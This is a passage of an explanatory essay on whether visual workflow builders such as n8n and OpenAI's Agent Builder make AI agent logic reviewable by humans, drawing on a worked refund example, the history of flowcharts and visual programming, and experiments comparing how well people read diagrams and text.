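# Whether visual workflow builders can make AI agent logic reviewable by humans

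## What is a visual workflow builder, and what does reviewing an agent's logic involve?

A visual workflow builder is an editor in which people make a program by placing boxes on a canvas and joining them with lines. Each box, or node, stands for one step, such as a database lookup or a call to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply). Each line, or edge, shows which step comes next or where data goes. Examples include n8n, Langflow, Google's Workflow Builder and OpenAI's Agent Builder. Their makers and users often say that the diagram lets non-programmers check what an AI system will do.

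Most of these editors have a similar layout. Hirzel (2022), an IBM researcher who surveyed programming with little or no handwritten code, describes a palette from which the user drags components, a canvas on which the user connects them, and a configuration pane for the details of each one. Diagrams take up a lot of screen space, and Hirzel lists the pane among the remedies because it moves detail off the canvas. Anyone checking the program therefore can't see all of it in the diagram alone.

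In an editor for AI systems, much of that detail concerns the language model. According to OpenAI's *Node reference*, the manual for the boxes, or nodes, in Agent Builder, a node that calls a model holds a prompt with the model's instructions and a choice of tools. Tools are functions outside the model that it can call, such as a search or an email service. Other nodes contain no model. An if/else node routes the run based on a condition, a while node repeats steps, and an approval node waits for a person. Notes hold comments and don't affect the run.

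### A refund system in seven nodes

Suppose a shop wants a program to answer customers' messages and pay small refunds without involving staff. The design below is invented but ordinary. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), the launch page for Agent Builder, shows a customer-service canvas with a classification step, an if/else node and a separate step for returns.

The run begins at *message arrives*. At *classify*, a language model reads the message and labels it as a refund request or as something else. *Look up order* fetches the order from the shop's database, and *check amount* compares the sum with a limit of $50. *Approval* pauses the run until an employee accepts or rejects the refund. *Refund* pays the money and *reply* sends the customer an answer. Nine edges join these seven nodes:

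| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Message arrives | Classify | Always |
| Classify | Look up order | Refund request |
| Classify | Reply | Any other request |
| Look up order | Check amount | Always |
| Check amount | Refund | At most $50 |
| Check amount | Approval | Above $50 |
| Approval | Refund | Employee accepts |
| Approval | Reply | Employee rejects |
| Refund | Reply | Always |

A message can take four routes through this graph:

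1. Any other request: message arrives, classify, reply.
2. A small refund: message arrives, classify, look up order, check amount, refund, reply.
3. A large refund that the employee accepts: message arrives, classify, look up order, check amount, approval, refund, reply.
4. A large refund that the employee rejects: message arrives, classify, look up order, check amount, approval, reply.

The graph has no loops, so these four routes are the only ones. A reader who has traced them can conclude that, if the nodes do what their labels describe, the shop never pays out more than $50 without an employee's consent.

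The refund system's nine edges show only control flow, the order in which steps run, including branches and loops. Data flow is the set of routes by which values pass from one step to another, and these can differ from the control flow. For example, the refund node uses the amount that *look up order* fetched, even when an approval step comes between them, and no edge joins the two directly. Some builders draw the two kinds of connection separately. The *Glossary* of a workflow tool for the web-publishing system Drupal defines a data edge as one that passes a value between nodes without controlling what runs.

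Behind the canvas there is a text file. Langflow's *Import and export flows* describes one in JSON, a common format for structured data: a list of nodes, each with an identifier, its settings and its x and y position on the canvas, then a list of edges, each with a source and a target, and finally the comments and the position of the viewing window. n8n also saves its workflows as JSON, according to n8n's *Export and import*. To run the file, a program called an engine turns it into a graph and works through the steps. The one in Roboflow's *Execution Engine*, from a maker of image-recognition software, checks that the input is complete and of the right type, works out the order of the steps, and keeps each step's output for the steps that need it. Positions usually serve only the human reader, but there are exceptions. When a workflow splits into several branches, n8n by default finishes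 one before it starts the next and takes them from top to bottom as they lie on the canvas, as n8n's *Understand execution order* explains, so moving a box can change what happens first. In simplified form, the file for the refund system might hold these two entries for the amount check and one of its exits:

```json
{"id": "check_amount", "type": "if_else",
 "settings": {"condition": "amount <= 50"},
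 "position": {"x": 640, "y": 210}}

{"source": "check_amount", "target": "refund", "when": true}
```

### Workflows and agents

The refund system contains a language model, but the shop decided in advance where the model's answer could lead. *Classify* has two exits, and no message can add a third. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this kind of system a workflow, meaning that the model and its tools follow code paths the developer set beforehand. In an agent, by contrast, the model directs the process. It receives a task, then repeatedly picks a tool and reads the result until the task is finished or the system reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

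The shop could instead have built an agent by writing a prompt ("answer the customer; ask an employee before refunding more than $50") and giving a model four tools, for looking up orders, asking an employee, paying refunds and sending replies. The canvas would show little more than a single box with its tools attached. The $50 rule would be a sentence in the prompt, and no edge would prevent the model from calling the refund tool before asking an employee.

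Vendors make much the same distinction. In n8n's *Key concept glossary*, a "chain" calls a model in a fixed sequence, while an agent decides which steps to take. Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview* recommends chat agents for conversations without fixed steps, and workflows for processes with a defined sequence or a human sign-off. But the terms are used loosely. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who say "agent" assume that everyone shares their definition, and OpenAI's *Agent Builder* guide defines a workflow as a combination of agents, tools and control-flow logic. The two are also often combined, since a workflow can contain a node in which an agent runs its own loop.

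To be useful, the term "agent logic" has to cover everything that determines what the system does: the graph, the prompts, the tools, any code, the settings and the model itself. The graph makes up a much larger share of that logic in one version of the refund system than in the other.

### Three things to review

A system is reviewable when a person can work out what it may do and find its faults in the time available. The definition includes a time limit because almost anyone could understand almost any program with enough time and help. The material a reviewer has to read depends on when the review takes place.

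Before the system goes into use, the reviewer examines the graph, its prompts and its settings to work out what could happen for any message a customer might send. In the refund design, a careful reader can find a fault without running anything. The only exit from *look up order* leads to *check amount*, so the graph has no route for a customer who quotes an order number that does not exist.

Once the system is running, the reviewer examines changes to it, such as a limit raised from $50 to $500 or a rewritten prompt in *classify*. The reviewer compares the old and new versions to check that the change does what its author intended and nothing else. This kind of review needs a pause between editing and use, which builders have not always provided. In earlier versions of n8n, saving an active workflow immediately made the changes live; n8n's *Announcing autosave* describes how the company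 separated saving from going live. Some customers want stricter review. In a post on n8n's forum, *How do you review n8n Enterprise workflows without a full staging environment?*, a user at an organisation with about 90 active workflow makers asks how to put every change through something like a pull request, in which a programmer submits a change for a colleague to inspect before it takes effect.

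After a run, the reviewer can examine its trace, the step-by-step record of what happened. For a refund, this would include the customer's message, the label the model gave it, the order, the amount, the employee's decision and the reply. Builders offer various ways to examine this record. n8n's *Debug executions*, for instance, explains how to load a past run's data into the editor and rerun the workflow on it.

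An agent that passes one of these reviews may still fail the others. The design shows every route but not how often *classify* mislabels a complaint as a refund request. A trace can show such an error, but only for the message it records, and a hundred error-free traces of small refunds are no evidence of how the agent handles large ones.

### What "reviewable" adds to "explainable"

Academics used the term "reviewable" before the current products existed. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) covers automated decisions about people's rights, interests or entitlements, which include decisions about refunds. Its model comes from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. They generally examine the process rather than whether the outcome was right. They check whether the official considered all the relevant information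 and nothing irrelevant, avoided even the appearance of bias, and did not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. The law imposes no general duty to give reasons.

An organisation makes a software system reviewable by recording, throughout the system's life, what others need to assess it. Cobbe and colleagues divide that life into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and split these stages into twelve steps, from procurement to disclosure.

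"Explainable" means something different. In machine-learning research, an explanation is usually an account of how a model works or how it arrived at a particular output. For *classify*, it might pick out the words that led the model to label a message as a refund request. That would help whoever edits the prompt, but it would not show why the shop chose $50, whether the database returned the right customer's order, or what the employee could see when accepting a refund. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often start in places like these, and that a reviewer can assess many of them by looking at what went in, what came out and what people did with it, without understanding the inside of the model. This favors visual builders, because a diagram of steps cannot show the inside of a language model, and on this account much of the reviewer's work does not require it.

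Other parts of Cobbe and colleagues' account fit visual builders less well. The information has to be relevant to the person who receives it, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. Even a complete diagram can be hard to review, because people who get too much information, or get it in the wrong form, may end up seeing less. Cobbe and colleagues also insist on recording "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to drift from the predefined workflow. A canvas shows only that predefined workflow, so it stays the same even if the shop's employee gets into the habit of accepting every refund unread.

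The paper argues from law and earlier scholarship, and does not test whether reviewers who have such records find more faults. It says that the practical side needs research, and that even useful transparency may not give a definitive understanding of how a process works. It also considers what a whole organisation should write down, which is broader than what a canvas shows. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether a given person can read a given diagram and notice what is wrong with it.

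### The claim in two strengths

On its launch page, OpenAI wrote that developers need "clearer visibility into how they work" as agent workflows grow more complex, and presented the canvas as the answer. In a testimonial there, the finance company Ramp credited the canvas with keeping "product, legal, and engineering on the same page". The mention of legal is relevant to reviewability because lawyers don't usually read code. But Ramp's figures (iteration cycles cut by 70%, and an agent live in two sprints instead of an expected two quarters) measure development speed and don't include a count of faults that lawyers found. The testimonial is also weak evidence because OpenAI, the vendor, selected it.

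Hirzel is more reserved. He says visual languages are easy to read and usually unambiguous, but their main weakness is that they are not always self-explanatory. He says people with some programming experience can use them readily, while complete amateurs may need training, though he thinks it can be easy.

The strong form of the claim is that any agent logic becomes reviewable once somebody draws it on a canvas. One clear counterexample would refute this, and the version of the refund system that fits in a single box is an obvious candidate. The weak form, that drawing makes some agent logic reviewable under certain conditions, is much harder to refute because its defenders can always add another condition. It is worth holding only if they can name the conditions (how much of the logic is in the graph, how large the graph is, who reads it and for which faults) and if the workflows people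 build tend to meet them. The seven-node refund system is close to the best case for the claim, since it has no loops, few routes and one call to a model that can only choose between two exits.

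## How have earlier attempts to program with diagrams fared?

People drew programs as boxes and lines before any computer could store a program in its own memory. In April 1947, the mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann published the first part of a report on planning programs for stored-program computers, according to History of Information's *Goldstine & von Neumann Write the First Theoretical Discussion of Programming*. In their drawings, which they called flow diagrams, a box stood for a calculation or a choice between two routes, and a line showed which step came next, much as on the refund system's canvas.

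Goldstine and von Neumann also wanted readers to find mistakes on paper. Priestley's *Flow Diagrams, Assertions, and Formal Methods* examines the special "assertion box" and the provision they made for checking that a diagram is consistent. An assertion box states what must be true whenever the run reaches that point, and performs no step itself. In the refund system, an assertion box in front of *refund* might read "the amount is at most $50, or an employee has accepted". A reviewer could then check each edge leading into the box against that sentence, without tracing every route from the start.

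ENIAC in Action's *ENIAC Monte Carlo Flow Diagram, 1947* reproduces the diagram for a program that simulated neutrons inside exploding atomic bombs. The program ran in the spring of 1948 on ENIAC, an early American computer. John von Neumann set out the plan in a letter and drafted the diagram. He revised it several times with Klara von Neumann and Nick Metropolis, and most of the people who had to read it had helped draw it.

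### Why programmers came to distrust flowcharts

Flowcharts worked less well when whole companies adopted them. *The Multiple Meanings of a Flowchart* (Ensmenger, 2016) describes how an American standard fixed the symbols in 1965 and an international one followed in 1973. Textbooks compared the flowchart to an architect's blueprint. An analyst would draw it, and a coder would translate it into code with little further thought. A 1963 cartoon in the trade magazine *Datamation*, though, captioned a simple flowchart "This is a flowchart. It is usually wrong." Many programmers wrote the program first and drew the chart afterwards because their managers required one, and Applied Data Research sold a product, Autoflow, that drew the chart from finished code.

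Flowcharts often became inaccurate because nobody updated them. Frederick Hosch, whom Ensmenger quotes, wrote in 1977 that programmers changed the program and ignored the chart, so by the time anyone needed the chart, it bore almost no relation to the program. He found that when managers did insist on updates, the chart soon became no easier to read than the code. Detailed charts were also about as long as the program or longer, and programmers complained of seven-page programs that needed twenty-page diagrams. The computer scientist Donald Knuth offered the flowchart of his own 1959 compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) as a warning, saying that readers would have found the code easier to understand.

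*The use of diagrams and flow charts* (2017) quotes Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, calling the flowchart "a most thoroughly oversold piece of program documentation." Brooks made an exception for charts that fit on one page, which he said showed decisions elegantly and gave a handy outline of a large program's phases. He wrote that this overview broke down once the chart ran over several pages joined by numbered connectors.

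Ensmenger treats the flowchart as a "boundary object" rather than a failure. Several groups can use a boundary object together although each understands it differently. Managers estimated costs from flowcharts, analysts planned with them, and programmers used them to explain their choices. A chart could help these groups talk even when it misdescribed the program. Ramp credited OpenAI's canvas with a similar benefit. Flowcharts gave companies that benefit for decades although they were often inaccurate, so agreement on a diagram is poor evidence that anyone has checked the program.

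Lois Haibt argued that a good flowchart should show what the program does "rather than what the programmer might expect it to do", so she wrote an early tool that drew flowcharts from code. Other designers went further and made the diagram itself the program.

### Diagrams that run

A diagram that a computer executes cannot fall behind the program in the way Hosch described, because editing the diagram changes the program. The first such systems appeared in the 1960s. At MIT, Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad (1963) let a person draw on a screen with a light pen while the computer kept chosen lines parallel or equal in length. Sketchpad produced engineering drawings, but his brother William applied interactive drawing to programs in a 1966 thesis, using boxes for operations and lines for the values passing between them. Later in the decade, researchers at the RAND Corporation built GRAIL, which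 recognised flowcharts sketched with a stylus and could run them. These systems needed expensive research machines and were not used outside the laboratory.

**Ladder logic** is a programming language based on wiring diagrams that electricians already used. Before programmable controllers arrived around 1970, electricians controlled machines with relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets, and drew the wiring as a ladder with one rung per circuit. In a ladder program, the symbols on a rung stand for switches and outputs, and the line between them stands for current. An output turns on when the switches before it let current through. Ladder logic is still a standard language for industrial controllers, largely because plant electricians could maintain the new machines with the skills they had.

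MathWorks introduced **Simulink** in the early 1990s. It is based on the block diagrams of control engineering, which its users had learned to read as students. Each box computes a mathematical function, and each line carries a signal, a quantity such as speed that changes over time. Car and aircraft makers use Simulink to simulate a controller and then generate the controller's code.

National Instruments, a maker of measuring equipment, released **LabVIEW** in 1986 for scientists and engineers who collect data from instruments. In a LabVIEW diagram, boxes are operations and wires carry data between them. A box runs once all its inputs have arrived, and a loop is drawn as a frame around the boxes it repeats. LabVIEW has lasted in laboratories and test departments, where it works directly with the company's equipment. Programmers disagree strongly about it. Drossbucket's *Hacker News folk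 wisdom on visual programming* sorts 1,304 comments from six discussions on a programmers' forum. LabVIEW was probably the most discussed tool in them, and it attracted both rants and defenders.

David Harel, an Israeli computer scientist, devised **statecharts** in the 1980s while advising engineers on aircraft electronics. Each box is a state that the system stays in until something happens, and each line is a change of state, labelled with the event that triggers it. Boxes can contain other boxes. In a statechart of the refund system, one line labelled "customer cancels" could leave an outer box and apply to every stage inside it, whereas a flowchart would need a separate line from each stage. Engineers still use statecharts to design reactive systems, which respond continually to outside events. Harel later wrote that tools such as Statemate and Rhapsody, both made by a company he had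 co-founded, could turn diagrams into code good enough for many of these systems, as long as the engineers were happy with the abstractions.

Prograph was the most ambitious attempt to write ordinary software with diagrams. It began in 1982 at Acadia University in Canada, where researchers who had used diagrams to explain programs decided that the diagrams were clearer than the code and should be executable. Boxes represented operations, lines carried data between them, and double-clicking a box opened the diagram inside it. The editor highlighted each operation as it ran, and users could hover over a line to see its value. The first commercial version appeared in 1989 and won a magazine award. Sales were rising when the company failed to raise money in late 1994, and it went into receivership the next year. Its successor company moved into custom web development, and Prograph left the market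 in the late 1990s.

In business software, one group drew the process and another built it. **BPMN**, a standard notation from 2004, uses boxes for tasks, diamonds for branches and arrows for the order of steps. **BPEL**, a text language from the same period, specified how computers should run a process that combined several online services. Companies drew in BPMN and translated the result into BPEL. This caused trouble because BPMN's arrows can lead from one step to almost any other, while BPEL mostly nests steps inside one another. The running program could therefore look quite different from the diagram that managers had approved. A 2011 revision of BPMN added rules for executing the diagrams directly. BPMN is still widely used, while BPEL has largely fallen out of use.

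**Yahoo Pipes** (2007) let web users combine news feeds. Each box fetched, filtered or merged items, and lines passed them to the next box. Yahoo closed the service in 2015 as it narrowed its business to search, communications and digital content.

In **Node-RED**, which two IBM engineers created in 2013, users draw lines between boxes that represent devices and online services, and messages travel along those lines. It spread among hobbyists and in industry because it is free and quickly connects equipment from different makers. Users can also write JavaScript inside a "function" box, which is a code node (a node that contains ordinary program text). The diagram shows the box but not the code inside it.

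**Scratch** (2007), from MIT's Media Lab, uses no lines. Its coloured blocks stand for instructions, snap together like puzzle pieces and run from top to bottom. Children use it to make games and animated stories. Hirzel points out that such notations can rule out syntax errors and even simple data type mismatches, because incompatible pieces don't fit together.

**Blueprints** has been part of Unreal Engine, a widely used video game engine, since 2014. Boxes represent events, functions or data, white lines show control flow, and coloured lines show data flow. It lasted because designers can change how a game behaves without writing C++, the engine's main programming language. One commenter in Drossbucket's collection complained that simple logic fills so much of the screen that the reader has to scroll or buy more monitors. Another praised how active routes light up during a run.

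### Brooks's objection and the replies to it

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) gave the best-known argument against expecting much from any of these notations. Its main claim was that no single development of any kind promised a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Brooks divided building software into the essential tasks of devising a complicated structure of ideas and the accidental tasks of expressing that structure in a programming language. A new notation mainly helps with the accidental tasks.

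Brooks also argued that software is "invisible and unvisualizable". A map can follow the shape of land and a floor plan the shape of a building, but a program has no shape in space. Drawing one takes several overlapping graphs, including control flow, data flow, timing and the dependencies between parts. These graphs don't match, and control flow and data flow differ even in the refund system. A designer could draw both on one canvas for its seven nodes. With several hundred nodes, each extra graph would make the others harder to see, and leaving one out would hide something a reviewer might need. Brooks predicted that graphical programming would produce nothing convincing. Part of his case, that the screens of the time were too small for a serious diagram, is weaker today.

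Harel (1992), in *Biting the silver bullet*, agreed with most of Brooks's specific points but not with his pessimism. He pointed to developments that had been too new or immature to influence Brooks, and thought Brooks had separated essence from accident too sharply, judged each remedy in isolation and looked only ten years ahead. On diagrams, Harel replied that much of a program's structure consists of what connects to what and what contains what. Lines and enclosing boxes show these relations naturally, even though the program has no physical shape. Statecharts are his example of a notation built this way.

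Brooks answered his critics in a later chapter, *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*. He shared Harel's enthusiasm for diagrams as aids to thought and design, but still held that no single drawing is the natural one for a program. The two agreed that a program needs several diagrams, each showing one aspect, and that some aspects are hard to diagram. Their remaining disagreement was over how much a set of partial diagrams can convey. Later experience partly supports both views. Statecharts are still used to show responses to events, and Simulink to show signals, but none of the notations above shows everything that determines a large program's behaviour.

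LabVIEW's defenders, as Drossbucket records, say that tangled diagrams come from inexperienced users who put everything on one canvas. They say a competent user folds groups of boxes into a subflow, a single box that opens to show its contents, just as a programmer divides text among many files. This is a fair reply to complaints about mess, but the result may still be hard to read. One commenter described a data-processing program whose top level was a simple row of six boxes, but the levels below grew complex so quickly that he printed screenshots and laid them out on the floor.

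Researchers who promoted visual languages in those years seldom tested them. In *Metacognitive Theories of Visual Programming*, Blackwell (1996) found that 41 of about 140 publications made substantial claims about how such languages help people think. The most popular theme, with 19 authors, was that pictures are natural or intuitive. Many authors claimed gains in productivity, but Blackwell's fuller account, *Metacognition among Diagram Users* (1998), mentions only one surveyed paper that compared projects in a visual and a text language. Blackwell also disputes the idea that pictures need no learning, citing a study of electronic circuit designers by Marian Petre and Thomas Green, which found that experts and novices see different things in the same diagram. Enthusiasm had faded by 1996, when Yourdon wrote in *Visual Programming* that the idea had been radical and exciting five years earlier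 but now made most developers yawn.

### What the lasting notations have in common

Some notations may have lasted because they serve a narrow field, use a fixed set of symbols and have readers who know those symbols. The table compares ten of the notations on these points.

| Notation | Main field | Set of boxes | Usual readers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder logic | Factory machines | Mostly fixed | Electricians | In use |
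| Statecharts | Reactive systems | Fixed | Engineers | In use |
| BPMN | Business processes | Fixed | Business analysts | In use |
| Scratch | Children's games and stories | Mostly fixed | Children, teachers | In use |
| Simulink | Control systems | Users can extend it | Control engineers | In use |
| LabVIEW | Measurement and testing | Users can extend it | Scientists, engineers | In use |
| Blueprints | Video games | Users can extend it | Game designers | In use |
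| Node-RED | Connected devices and services | Users can extend it | Hobbyists, engineers | In use |
| Yahoo Pipes | Web feeds | Fixed | Web users | Closed in 2015 |
| Prograph | General software | Users could extend it | Programmers | Withdrawn in the late 1990s |

A narrow field is the explanation that best fits which tools survived. All eight survivors serve a recognisable field, though video game logic is a broad one, and Prograph had none. But Yahoo Pipes did a narrower job than most of the survivors and still closed, so a narrow field is not enough. Prograph is also weaker evidence than it appears. Its company ran out of money while sales were growing, so we can't tell whether programmers would have managed large Prograph programs for another twenty years.

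The idea of a fixed vocabulary fits the eight surviving systems poorly, since users can add new boxes in four of them. Blueprints is the clearest counterexample, because a programmer can write a new box in C++ and hand it to a designer. It is more accurate to say that people working in one field see the same boxes often enough to learn them. Game designers, for example, see the same events and movements in project after project.

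Many of the visual languages that survived have users who were trained to read the diagrams, often before the software existed. Electricians knew ladder diagrams and control engineers knew block diagrams before either could run as a program. Scratch's users had no such training, and Hirzel takes its success as a sign that amateurs can learn a visual language easily. That may be true for small programs that children write themselves, but finding faults in someone else's program is a different task.

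Bundling could also explain much of the pattern. Many of the surviving notations come with a product that people want for other reasons, such as a factory controller, an instrument from National Instruments or a licence for Unreal Engine, whereas Prograph had to sell on the merits of its diagrams. Ten well-known cases aren't enough to separate this cause from the others, and the table omits notations that failed early and left few traces.

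Agent builders only partly fit the pattern. They are used for many kinds of work, from refunds to research, and much of their vocabulary is open, since two model nodes can behave quite differently depending on their prompts. Their makers also hope that people such as lawyers will read the diagrams, but lawyers have no equivalent of the ladder diagrams that electricians already know. On these points, agent builders resemble Node-RED more than ladder logic.

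How widely or how long a diagram tool was used doesn't show how easy its diagrams were to review. Companies required flowcharts for years while programmers joked that the charts were wrong. Prograph let its users watch values move through a running diagram, which helped them find faults, but it disappeared. LabVIEW survived, but one team in Drossbucket's collection had to build its own system before colleagues could review each other's changes. The team's tools took screenshots of each diagram before and after a change and uploaded them to a server, where reviewers could draw rectangles on the pictures and attach comments. Part of the difficulty, Hirzel notes, is that visual languages tend to depend on their own editors, so ordinary tools for searching and comparing text are of little use. The LabVIEW team showed that careful review of diagrams is possible with added software, but the commenter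 who described its system didn't report how many faults reviewers caught, or would have caught in text.

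## Do people understand a program better as a diagram or as text?

Whether people understand a program better as a diagram or as text depends largely on what they are trying to find out. Researchers can test this by showing people the same program in both forms and comparing how quickly and accurately they answer questions about it. Whitley (1997), in *Visual Programming Languages and the Empirical Evidence For and Against*, reviewed the few results available after a decade of active work on visual languages and called for more. Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, in *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, later summarised many of the same experiments and concluded that flowcharts can beat text at certain tasks, but that nobody had shown a practical advantage across the whole of programming.

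### Forward and backward questions

Suppose the shop has repaired the fault in its refund system, so that a customer who quotes an order number that doesn't exist is now asked for the right one. A programmer could write the new rule as a series of nested tests:

```
if order exists:
    if amount <= 50: refund
    else:
        if employee accepts: refund
        else: reject
else: ask for order number
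```

The same rule also works as a list of actions, each with its conditions:

```
refund:               if order exists and (amount <= 50 or employee accepts)
reject:               if order exists and amount > 50 and not employee accepts
ask for order number: if not order exists
```

A forward question gives the input and asks for the outcome, such as "The order exists, the amount is $80 and the employee says no. What happens?" In the nested version, the reader follows the tests down the page to *reject*. In the list, readers have to check one line after another until they find one whose conditions match.

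A backward question starts from the action, such as "What must have been true for the system to pay a refund?" The reader can find the answer on one line of the list. In the nested version, *refund* appears twice, so the reader has to find both places and collect the conditions that lead to each.

Green tested professional programmers on both tasks in *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers* (1977). He found that nested forms gave them relatively better access to the information needed to answer forward questions. Gilmore and Green showed in 1984 that lists by action did the same for backward questions. They proposed the **match-mismatch hypothesis**, which holds that people do best when the notation displays the information they need to answer the question. If this is right, no notation is best for everything, because each makes some facts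 easy to find and others harder.

Safety reviewers usually ask backward questions. They start from an action that could do harm, such as a payment or a deleted file, and ask what would allow it. The earlier conclusion that the shop never pays more than $50 without an employee's consent answers a backward question. Forward questions are more common in testing, when someone tries a sample message, and after a complaint, when the input is already known.

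The refund canvas seems well suited to backward questions because *Refund* is a single box, and a reviewer can trace back from the two edges that enter it. But a reviewer can start from the same point in the text list by action, so the drawing itself may not be what helps.

### LabVIEW's conditionals against text

Green, Petre and Bellamy (1991) tested this with LabVIEW, the wiring-diagram language for laboratory instruments. Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames (1997) describe the experiment in detail in *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements* because they repeated it. The five participants had used LabVIEW for at least six months and had five to fifteen years of general programming experience. Each participant worked through 16 screens, each showing a small set of rules and one question about them. The rules arbitrarily linked conditions such as *hungry* and *thirsty* to actions such as *jump*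 and *sail*, so nobody could guess the answers from general knowledge.

Two of the four notations were text and closely resembled the two versions of the refund rule above. The other two came from LabVIEW. In the "gates" notation, wires run from the conditions on the left to the actions on the right, through circuit designers' symbols for AND, OR and NOT. This is a backward form, like the list by action. The "boxes" notation is a forward form, in which each condition is a frame with a true/false switch, and the frames are nested. Clicking a switch shows what happens in the other case.

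Participants took about twice as long to answer from the diagrams as from the text. A gap that consistent would be very unlikely if the format made no difference (p = 0.002). How well the notation suited the question also mattered, but less than the researchers had expected and much less than whether participants used text or diagrams.

Some of the delay may have come from the boxes, because participants had to click through the switches to explore the rules, while the text showed everything at once. Not every diagram has this problem, but a canvas that keeps settings in a separate pane also makes the reader click to see them.

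*When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* (Green and Petre, 1992) extended the work. Arab (2017), in class slides with the same title, reports that the study added a second task and a group of electronics designers, who knew circuit diagrams thoroughly. Participants saw two programs side by side and judged whether they were the same. They were fastest when both were text and slowest when both were diagrams, and the difference was surprisingly large. Green and Petre attributed this to "knots", places where the structure is hard to scan, which they found in the diagrams but not in the text. If they are right, a diagram without knots might do better.

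### The replication

Kiper and colleagues used the same 16 screens with nine programmers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. All had more than three years of programming experience, but none had more than a passing acquaintance with LabVIEW. Text won again:

| Notation | Mean response time |
|---|---|
| Text, list by action | 57 seconds |
| Text, nested | 67 seconds |
| LabVIEW boxes | 107 seconds |
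| LabVIEW gates | 193 seconds |

On average, the programmers took about 2.4 times as long with the diagrams as with the text. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers left out a tenth programmer who had extraordinary trouble, particularly with the diagrams. But these programmers had read text for years and were new to LabVIEW, so the test favoured text more than the 1991 experiment did.

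Kiper and colleagues ran a second experiment that included people who work with technology but don't program regularly, such as engineers and technical managers. This group is closer to the intended audience for agent builders. The non-programmers also answered faster from text, but switching to diagrams slowed them down proportionately less than it slowed the programmers. So practice probably explains part of the programmers' advantage with text, but not all of it.

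The second experiment also changed the gates notation. Participants in the replication had complained that the wires were hard to follow, especially where they crossed, so the researchers let users click on an action to highlight the wires leading into it, which helps with backward questions. A new group of nine programmers averaged 92 seconds with this version. They were also about 13% faster on the unchanged notations, and adjusting for that gives 104 seconds, a little more than half of the original 193. The improved diagram was still slower than either text notation had been in the replication, but a notation's readability clearly depends a good deal on the editor's features.

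### Does the hypothesis hold for diagrams?

Moher and colleagues (1993) kept the design and the questions but replaced LabVIEW with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between circles to show what can happen next. They drew one version to suit forward questions and two to suit backward questions. According to Blackwell and colleagues, only the results for the text versions matched the hypothesis. With all three nets, even the one designed for forward questions, participants answered backward questions faster than forward ones. Two of the nets did worse than their text counterparts, and the third did about as well.

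Chattratichart and Kuljis, in *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture*, found something similar in older data from Curtis and colleagues (1989). When the layout branched, readers of flowchart-like diagrams took roughly 36 seconds to answer a forward question and 35 to answer a backward one, although such diagrams show the order of steps and should make forward questions easier.

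Chattratichart and Kuljis then ran two experiments with first-year students. In the first, 21 students read short diagrams that rarely needed scrolling, and an equivalent text. Backward questions took longer than forward ones with the text, but about as long with the diagrams that showed the order of steps. In the second, 60 students had to scroll through longer diagrams, and backward questions took significantly longer in all five layouts.

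Their explanation is that readers can follow a diagram's lines in either direction only when the whole diagram fits on the screen. This would be a problem for safety reviewers, who mostly need to trace a program backward. But the two experiments also used different programs and layouts, so length is a plausible but unproven cause.

The first experiment also compared control flow with data flow. Students who learned the data-flow diagrams first answered 66% of the data-flow questions correctly. They scored in the high seventies on control flow, and the other students scored in the high seventies on both. Students in the wider survey already knew mostly step-by-step programming languages, which may explain the difference. Agent builders whose edges mainly show the order of steps may therefore be easier for beginners than LabVIEW.

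### Separating the symbols from the layout

A flowchart differs from a page of text in its symbols and its layout. *Representation of Information in Software Documentation* (Boehm-Davis, 1983) summarises a General Electric project in which Curtis and colleagues tested the two separately. They combined three kinds of symbol with three layouts to make nine formats. The symbols were ordinary English, a program design language (a terse mixture of English and code) and flowchart-like ideograms. The layouts were sequential, branching and hierarchical. For example, the same program could appear as English in a straight column or as program design language spread along branches.

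In the comprehension experiment, 72 professional programmers answered questions about three programs from this documentation alone. They answered forward and backward questions faster from the design language or the ideograms than from English. The branching layout was fastest on average for forward questions and tied with the hierarchical layout for fastest on backward questions. When programmers had to work out the value of a variable, neither the symbols nor the layout made a significant difference.

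The debugging experiment comes closest to a review. Another 36 professionals compared faulty code with correct documentation and looked for three errors in each program. They took 18.7 minutes with ordinary English, 14.5 with the design language, which is terse text, and 14.2 with ideograms. Ideograms were more than four minutes faster than English but barely faster than the design language. A further 36 programmers, who had to write a missing section of code, took 29.7 minutes from English, 23.9 from ideograms and 20.5 from the design language. They averaged 2.4, 1.4 and 0.8 errors respectively.

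These results matter for agents because so many of their rules are in prose. Moving the $50 limit from a sentence in a prompt to a node on a canvas might well make it easier to check, but writing it as one line of structured text might help just as much. One weakness of the comparison with prose is that the English versions described each variable in words while the other formats used the names in the code, so programmers had to translate. A lawyer who never looks at the code would not have to.

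Layout mattered more than symbols when programmers had to modify a program. This experiment compared three kinds of text, without ideograms, and the branching layout was considerably better than the other two. Some of the benefit people credit to diagrams may therefore come from placing alternatives side by side, which text can also do.

In the project's last experiment, 72 programmers changed programs in which several processes run at once and exchange messages. They were fastest with resource diagrams, which show the communication between processes, and slowest with Petri nets, another type of diagram. The text-based design language came in between, even though 71% of the programmers called it the easiest to use.

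*Control flow and data structure documentation* supports the same conclusion. In its two experiments, which used a 223-line program that managed five lists of items, the content of the documentation mattered more than its format. Readers did better with documentation of how the program stored its data than with documentation of the order of its steps, in both text and picture form.

### Experiments that favoured diagrams

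In five experiments published in 1977, Ben Shneiderman and colleagues found no significant benefit from detailed flowcharts. David Scanlan, who taught data structures, doubted that this settled the question. His students overwhelmingly preferred flowcharts to pseudocode, which is program-like text written for people rather than computers. In *Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode* (1989), Scanlan tested whether they also understood flowcharts better. Structured flowcharts allow only a few standard ways of combining steps, so a line cannot lead to an arbitrary step.

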